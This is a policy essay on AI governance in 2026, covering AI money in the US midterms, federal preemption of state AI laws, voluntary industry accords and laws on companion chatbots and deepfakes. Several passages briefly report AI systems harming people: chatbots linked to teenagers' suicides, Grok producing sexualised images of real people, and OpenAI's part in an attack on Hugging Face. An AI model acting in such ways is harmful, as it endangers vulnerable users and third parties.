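The clearest diplomatic step in 2026 owed little to any consensus report. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American government had no nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel and had opposed the UN's panel. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Governments can evidently agree to talk about accidents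 before they agree on how dangerous AI is, but an incident channel is of little use unless they report embarrassing failures through it.

Critics of consensus-building worry that it gives governments an excuse to wait. Cigarette companies spent decades calling for more research, and AI companies could do the same whenever a scientific panel admits uncertainty. The International AI Safety Report calls part of this problem the "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

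Governments can act before experts agree on a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The measure is worth paying for if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. The expected benefit is $19 billion at the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, and $150 billion at the experts' 3 per cent, so both groups should support the measure even though their estimates differ about eightfold. At the 0.12 per cent estimated by the sceptics in the 2024 study, the expected benefit is only $6 billion. They should oppose the measure unless they think the disaster would cost more than $10 trillion, as extinction surely would.

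The calculation depends on the claim that the measure would halve the risk, and people who agree about the danger often disagree about how much a measure would reduce it. A scientific panel could therefore help governments more by assessing how well particular safeguards work than by trying to agree on the chance of catastrophe. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely come with any measure of their real-world effects. It is considering a brief on the subject, which governments could make far more useful by giving the panel access to developers' internal test results.

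## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections: can regulators keep their leverage?

Better evidence helps a government only if the government can still make AI companies act on it. Regulatory leverage is this practical ability to make companies accept rules they would rather avoid. During a multi-year takeoff, AI companies gain revenue, investors and customers, and governments start to rely on their products. Each year of delay may therefore make binding rules harder to pass, even if the case for them gets stronger.

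But voters can also punish legislators for doing too little. Delay weakens regulators only if the industry's influence grows faster than public demand for rules. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were an early test of this, because AI investors and executives spent heavily both for and against regulation.

### How AI companies gain influence

Election money is the most visible kind of influence. Much of it goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising about candidates but can't coordinate with their campaigns.

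Companies also lobby officials and supply them with analysis. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions, which a legislator needs expert staff to spot.

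A third kind of influence comes from the economy's dependence on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled in the spring. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July. Revenue figures for the leading developers are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. In September, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In August, Reuters cited a single source in reporting that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion.

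Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that anyone with an index fund has gained from the rise in technology shares, so many ordinary savers have a stake in these companies. In November, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, and it rehired him 11 days after he left. A president who intervenes to bring back a company's chief executive may hesitate to impose rules that would hurt its share price.

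Companies can also threaten to leave a market or withhold a product. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Leaving the United States would cost an American company much more. Governments can also threaten companies, as Trump did after the midterms when he said he would penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. The order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June also showed how fast a government can act.

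### Who paid, and how much

Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI super PAC networks by money raised, launched in August 2025. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, launched months later to oppose it and favours stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

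Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* lists Leading the Future's main donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. But a large gift for other work can free up other people's donations for campaigning, which weakens the restriction.

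The spending figures and results in the table come from NDTV Profit, and the donation figures come from Truthdig and Scripps News. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Raised | About $126 million by 29 October | About $80 million |
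| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |

Other published totals differ, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, but NDTV Profit describes this as money committed, and Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million gift. Two trackers put spending by all AI super PACs at $72.3 million and $79 million, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. The $72.3 million figure, which Gage uses, covers only spending for or against federal candidates in official filings up to 6 November. The $117 million probably includes state races, running costs and general advertising. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, for instance, confirmed spending over $5 million on ads promoting data centres in three states.

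The two networks' spending was about 1 per cent of the $11.87 billion that the research firm AdImpact estimates federal races cost. But people with large interests in AI also gave money that was not labelled as AI spending. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, spent more than $445 million. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. AI regulation may not have been their main reason for giving, but politicians who want their support have an incentive to consider their views on it.

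### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In June he ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two networks combined. Rogelberg (2026) puts the total at $27 million, which may include spending by allied groups.

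With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Bores had 35 per cent and the winner, Micah Lasher, had 39.1 per cent, according to HR NEWS. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the attack ads do not obviously explain Bores's defeat. Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million in support from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg.

The industry didn't get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores didn't support. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. After the race, OpenAI employees protested so strongly against Brockman's donations that he cancelled the second one. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only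 named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again.

The attack could still discourage other legislators. Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's super PAC, which used a very large fund to punish opponents of its policies. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on attack ads might decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. Nobody can count the bills that were never introduced for this reason, so election results could understate the money's effect.

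### Did the money change who won?

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, but most of its general-election money went to safe seats. Suppose a group backed 40 candidates who each had a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had a 50 per cent chance. It would expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money had no effect.

Competitive races are a better test, and the network lost all three that Gage counts. In South Carolina's Senate race, it supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the spending for Graham range from $3.2 million in the filings Gage used to $4.8 million in press reports. Andrews won, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

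These losses don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who received it, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Lau and colleagues put their new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

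The national swing was strong enough that Public First's Democrats mostly won and its Republicans mostly lost, although the network supported both for the same reason. Two newer groups that attack allies of the AI industry claimed to have beaten all 11 of their targets. One senator was on both lists, so they had ten separate targets, nine of them Republicans. The defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because a swing to the Democrats can't explain it. But he was only one candidate and may have lost for local reasons.

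Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar claim about voting records. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as AI "boosters". Judging whether their views on AI hurt them requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

Better evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey still doesn't show which came first, since people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he supported them.

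### How much voters cared

The polls seem to disagree about whether AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

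The difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. A voter who cares most about rent can call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately, but will choose the cost of living from a list of issues. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Voters were clearest about local data centres. They voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped construction. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, which doesn't match these figures. Residents mostly worried about water, noise and electricity bills, so the votes don't show much about what they want from frontier AI rules. However, two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll thought AI would do society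 more harm than good. In an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Public hostility therefore grew as the industry got richer, contrary to what the worry about leverage predicts. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. That fear may not last. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI alone would need about seven hours to take in what Leading the Future spent, so the industry could afford to spend far more in 2028. Public attention could also move to another issue, while companies will still employ lobbyists.

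### What the industry can still block

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, so an industry that can't defeat its critics in elections may only need to keep a few allies in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats the Democrats will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and, if everyone voted, 290 members of the House, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

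Election money doesn't guarantee that the politicians it helps will vote as donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But a legislator who supports regulation in general might still agree to weaken a particular clause, and donors with good access can ask for that in private.

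### Who gets to write the rules

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters to AI companies because states have passed AI safety laws and Congress has not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

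States have had mixed results since then. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill passed a House committee without dissent, then failed after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the industry asked him to veto it.

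In Congress, the main proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft in June would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that these companies would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside checks. In return, states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

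On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Suppose the federal law required incident reports within seven days and a state required them within three. The July version would have blocked the state's shorter deadline, but Trahan's new version would allow it. The outcome is less clear for a state law with a shorter deadline but smaller fines. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was also unclear who would decide which law was more protective.

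Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. By 1 December he hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's new version has a clear advantage in a gradual takeoff, because states could add protections as AI changes without waiting for Congress. A fixed national ceiling would leave everyone with the first rules Congress passed. But the new version may be less likely to pass, because it gives companies less reason to support it. They have been willing to discuss federal duties partly because they want relief from state laws, and Trahan's version would leave the strictest state laws in place.

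The industry doesn't clearly benefit if Congress does nothing, though, because California's and New York's laws would stay in place and other states could add more. The threat of more state laws may be the strongest leverage that supporters of regulation have in Congress, and they would be unwise to trade it for federal duties that companies would mostly have accepted anyway.

### The White House Accord

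The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding" and the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

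The accord could still help if auditors gain experience that a later law can build on. But it also gives companies a reason to argue that a law is unnecessary, much as the tobacco industry's voluntary agreements did in Britain.

### Do AI companies want to be regulated?

Some AI companies say they support regulation. Anthropic said in February that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while other donors opposed regulation, according to WYSU (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, even though its president was helping to fund a network that wants light rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits.

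Critics reply that companies support the rules they can tolerate. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." The rules that developers and safety advocates both accept mostly require disclosure and audits, which rarely stop a company from releasing a product. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than smaller rivals, although the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold would exempt most small firms.

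The split between companies probably makes it harder for any one company to control the debate. Leading the Future would have faced much less opposition without Anthropic's money. But both networks promote AI, and their donors have invested in it. If these donors fund most of the debate, politicians may hear a lot about which safety rules frontier developers should follow and little about whether anyone should build some of these systems at all.

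### Regulatory capture and how to resist it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over regulation that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the risk in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

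| How companies gain influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts measure how often experts thought of each method, not how well it works, and 17 people are too few for small differences to mean much. The interviews also took place before either super PAC network existed. They still suggest that winning elections is only a small part of the problem. A company can benefit before any vote by persuading Congress to debate audits rather than limits on training.

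Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society groups. Election spending is an obvious place to require more disclosure, because Leading the Future's nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors. Congress could require any group that buys political advertising to name its large donors, whichever side it is on.

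Governments need money to build their own AI expertise. The June draft would give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is a large sum for a small office, but $100 million a year is less than twice what Leading the Future spent on one election cycle.

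If the industry's influence is likely to grow, governments should get binding powers early, even if they don't use all of them yet. The June draft would have set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and required independent audits every six months. But the audit and transparency duties, like the freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Letting the freeze expire protects regulators, because states regain their powers if Congress does nothing. If the duties expire too, companies can escape them by blocking renewal in 2029, when the industry may be much richer. Congress could let the freeze expire and keep the duties in force until it votes to change them.

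## Laws on chatbots and fake intimate images: do present harms crowd out catastrophic risks?

While Congress argued over rules for frontier developers, it passed a law against fake intimate images almost without opposition. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes see this as part of a wider pattern, in which legislators meet people whom AI has hurt and pass laws in response to their stories. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to testify, so laws to prevent one wait. In a takeoff that lasts years, there might always be a newer and more visible harm to deal with first.

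Attention to present harms could crowd out work on catastrophic risks in three ways. Legislatures have limited time, and hearings on chatbots take up some of it. Voters and politicians may conclude from a run of new laws that the government has dealt with AI. Or the laws may regulate how people use AI without restricting which models companies develop. It matters which of these is happening because they need different remedies. More legislative staff, for example, would help with a shortage of time but not with a law that fails to cover model development.

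### What prompted the laws and what they require

| Law | What prompted it | From bill to law |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, among other cases | 11 months, over two attempts |
| SB 243 (California) | A teenager's suicide | 8 months |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California) | Another teenager's suicide | 7 months |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images (EU) | Sexualised pictures made with the Grok chatbot | 8 months, as part of the Omnibus |

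Senators first introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after a Texas student used AI to make fake nude pictures of his classmates. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The House passed the reintroduced bill by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025 (Rogers, 2026), and President Trump signed it in May.

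The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that this ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces the removal rules, platforms must now remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that a violation can cost $53,088. The company whose model made the image has no duties under the Act unless it also publishes the image or runs a platform.

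California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, campaigned alongside the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. The bill passed the state Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, published by Padilla's office.

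The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and, every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

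Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which replaced SB 243's rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Adam's Law is much more demanding. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot to children, an operator must assess the risks and document how it will reduce them, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains. By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Most of these duties start in July 2027. Operators also need an independent safety audit by 2029, then every two years. An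 earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature (2026).

California also banned toys containing chatbots for four years, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors.

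In 2024, the EU told its member states to criminalise making and sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, according to EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?*. Users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, later made sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. Members of the European Parliament responded by adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it covers services without adequate safeguards as well as apps designed to undress people. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

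Enforcement began slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible on the ban's first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act.

Each of these laws applies closer to AI development than the one before. The Take It Down Act deals with images that someone has already published, Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before release, and the EU ban affects which safeguards a developer builds into an image generator. Laws on present harms can therefore regulate development as well as use. But each of these laws covers only particular harmful outputs, and a developer could comply with all of them and still release a model that could attack a power grid.

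### Sixty-seven deepfake laws and two frontier laws

Counts of American state laws seem at first to strongly support the crowding-out claim. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found 144 new AI laws in 2025, of which 67 dealt with deepfakes and two dealt with frontier models (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, including 14 about companion chatbots or something similar. Only Illinois's legislature had passed a frontier safety bill, though Connecticut had adopted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees.

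| New state laws | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws, MultiState | 144 | – |
| All AI laws, Brennen | 159 | 109 |
| Deepfakes, MultiState | 67 | – |
| Companion chatbots, Brennen | 2 | 14 |
| Frontier safety | 2 | 1 passed by a legislature |

The totals depend on which laws each organisation counts. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private AI developers and deployers, while MultiState finds 28 laws from 2025 alone that give them specific duties.

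The number of laws is also a poor measure of their force. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports that most deepfake laws create an offence or a right to sue within one state, and that few put duties on the websites that host the images. Each state therefore needs its own law. But almost every leading American developer does business in California, so one Californian law can cover most frontier developers, and a second state's law adds much less. There would be many more deepfake laws than frontier laws even if legislators cared equally about both.

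Penalties vary just as much. Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 for each affected child, so a violation affecting 200 children could cost $1 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, however many people it endangers.

Federal politics affected the 2026 figures too. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects the federal government shouldn't preempt. Brennen thinks this may have influenced which laws states passed. The White House also consistently opposed state rules for frontier models. So chatbot bills may have succeeded where frontier bills failed because they met less resistance, not because they used up legislators' time.

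The frontier bills that passed weren't especially slow. SB 53 took about nine months in 2025, about as long as SB 243, although SB 1047, the stricter predecessor to SB 53, was vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

### Does one worry displace another?

Most of the public argument has been about whether talk of catastrophic risks distracts from present harms, rather than the reverse. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and more attention to present risks.

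*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

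Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The only hint that it distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

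This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and it is not direct evidence about how legislators spend their time. The experiment also tested whether reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms, while the crowding-out claim is that present harms distract people from catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's published data include a group that read only about immediate harms, so a researcher could compare that group with the control group to see whether concern about catastrophe fell.

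Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Legislators who focus first on chatbots may share their voters' priorities.

There is better evidence that a small measure can weaken support for a larger one, though it comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported experiments in which people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose to enrol households automatically in green energy plans. Automatic enrolment seemed to offer a cheap solution. Support for the tax no longer fell when the researchers explained how little enrolment would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Sponsors of a chatbot law could likewise say plainly that it does nothing about hacking or weapons.

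American voters don't yet seem to think the government has dealt with AI. States have been passing more than 100 AI laws a year, but most Americans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little.

### How present-harm laws could help

Laws against present harms are worth having for their own sake. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her needs it removed this week, whatever happens to frontier AI.

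These laws may also make it easier to govern larger risks. Padilla predicted that SB 243 would become the "bedrock for further regulation", and within a year California had built a much stronger law on it. Regulators who enforce Adam's Law will have to hire people who can judge developers' risk assessments, and auditors will have a reason to learn how to test models. But a child psychologist who can tell when a chatbot is manipulating a teenager won't necessarily be able to judge whether it can hack a bank.

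Lawsuits over chatbots could also clarify who pays when AI causes harm. In May 2025 a federal judge let Setzer's mother pursue claims that the chatbot was a defective product. If higher courts accept that chatbots can be treated as products, companies whose AI agents damage strangers' computers might face similar claims. But courts act after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

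Coalitions may be the most important benefit of campaigning for these laws. Encode AI, an advocacy group that campaigned for SB 53, also supported Adam's Law in committee. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. It reports, based partly on message tests with 1,063 people, that concern rises when campaigns focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. However, parents who join a campaign to regulate chatbots may lose interest once the rules pass.

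Concern about a present harm directly helped a frontier law in the one real test Congress has provided. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, partly out of fear that it would block child-safety rules. That left California free to pass its frontier law, SB 53, two months later. But Trump's order in December spared child-safety laws, so parents' groups now have less reason to oppose a federal deal that overrides only frontier laws.

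### California and the EU

California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on chatbots, in the same session. Newsom signed the first on 29 September 2025 and the second two weeks later. Hours after signing SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots were safe, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. As with SB 1047, he seems to have objected to the bill's strictness rather than its subject. In September 2026 he signed more than ten child-safety bills in one day, so legislative time can't have been very scarce.

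The following year fits the crowding-out claim somewhat better. California strengthened its chatbot law before any company had filed an annual report under the old one, but kept SB 53's narrow definition of an incident even though the Hugging Face attack had fallen outside it. Timing could explain the difference, since Adam's Law had been in progress since February, whereas OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July and the legislature finished for the year at the end of August.

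In the EU, the Omnibus delayed rules that protect people from present harms from AI in hiring, credit and policing, while the duties on frontier AI went ahead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if present harms were crowding out catastrophic risks. But the same law added the ban on fake intimate images, so legislators did act quickly on one present harm.

How easily people can see the harm seems to matter most. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online knows she is a victim, and a newspaper can report it, but job applicants usually never learn that an algorithm wrongly rejected them. American states followed the same pattern. In the year they passed 14 chatbot laws, Brennen writes, broad protection against algorithmic discrimination suffered a "near total collapse".

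Visible harms may therefore crowd out hidden ones, whether present or future. The evidence fits this explanation better than the idea that present risks crowd out future ones. Industry opposition is again a rival explanation, because rules on hiring and credit affect thousands of ordinary companies, while very few respectable companies would defend an app that makes fake nude images of people.

Crowding out may be a bigger problem in enforcement than in legislation. The EU's AI Office shares responsibility for the new ban with national authorities, and it also supervises frontier models with its small evaluation team. Officials can easily postpone looking into doubts about whether a developer has tested its model properly, because these rarely involve a victim waiting for an answer, as complaints about fake nude pictures do.

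### Rules that serve both purposes

Legislators can write some rules that protect people now and also reduce catastrophic risk. Adam's Law requires independent audits, which SB 53 does not. If California extended audits to frontier developers, the same auditor could check whether a model's safeguards keep working during long use. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test for that weakness could protect distressed teenagers, and a similar test could show whether an agent still follows its instructions after working for ten hours.

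Incident reporting could also help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. By 2028, California's attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots, while reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services. The two offices could share a database and a small technical team, which might notice when the same fault was causing both kinds of incident. Whistleblower protections like Connecticut's would help too if they covered every serious danger from a company's models, including harm to children.

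Takedown deadlines, age checks and toy bans do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and politicians shouldn't present them as progress on it. When one agency is responsible for both chatbots and frontier models, the law could reserve some of the agency's staff and budget for frontier work, so that a rush of chatbot complaints doesn't take all its time.
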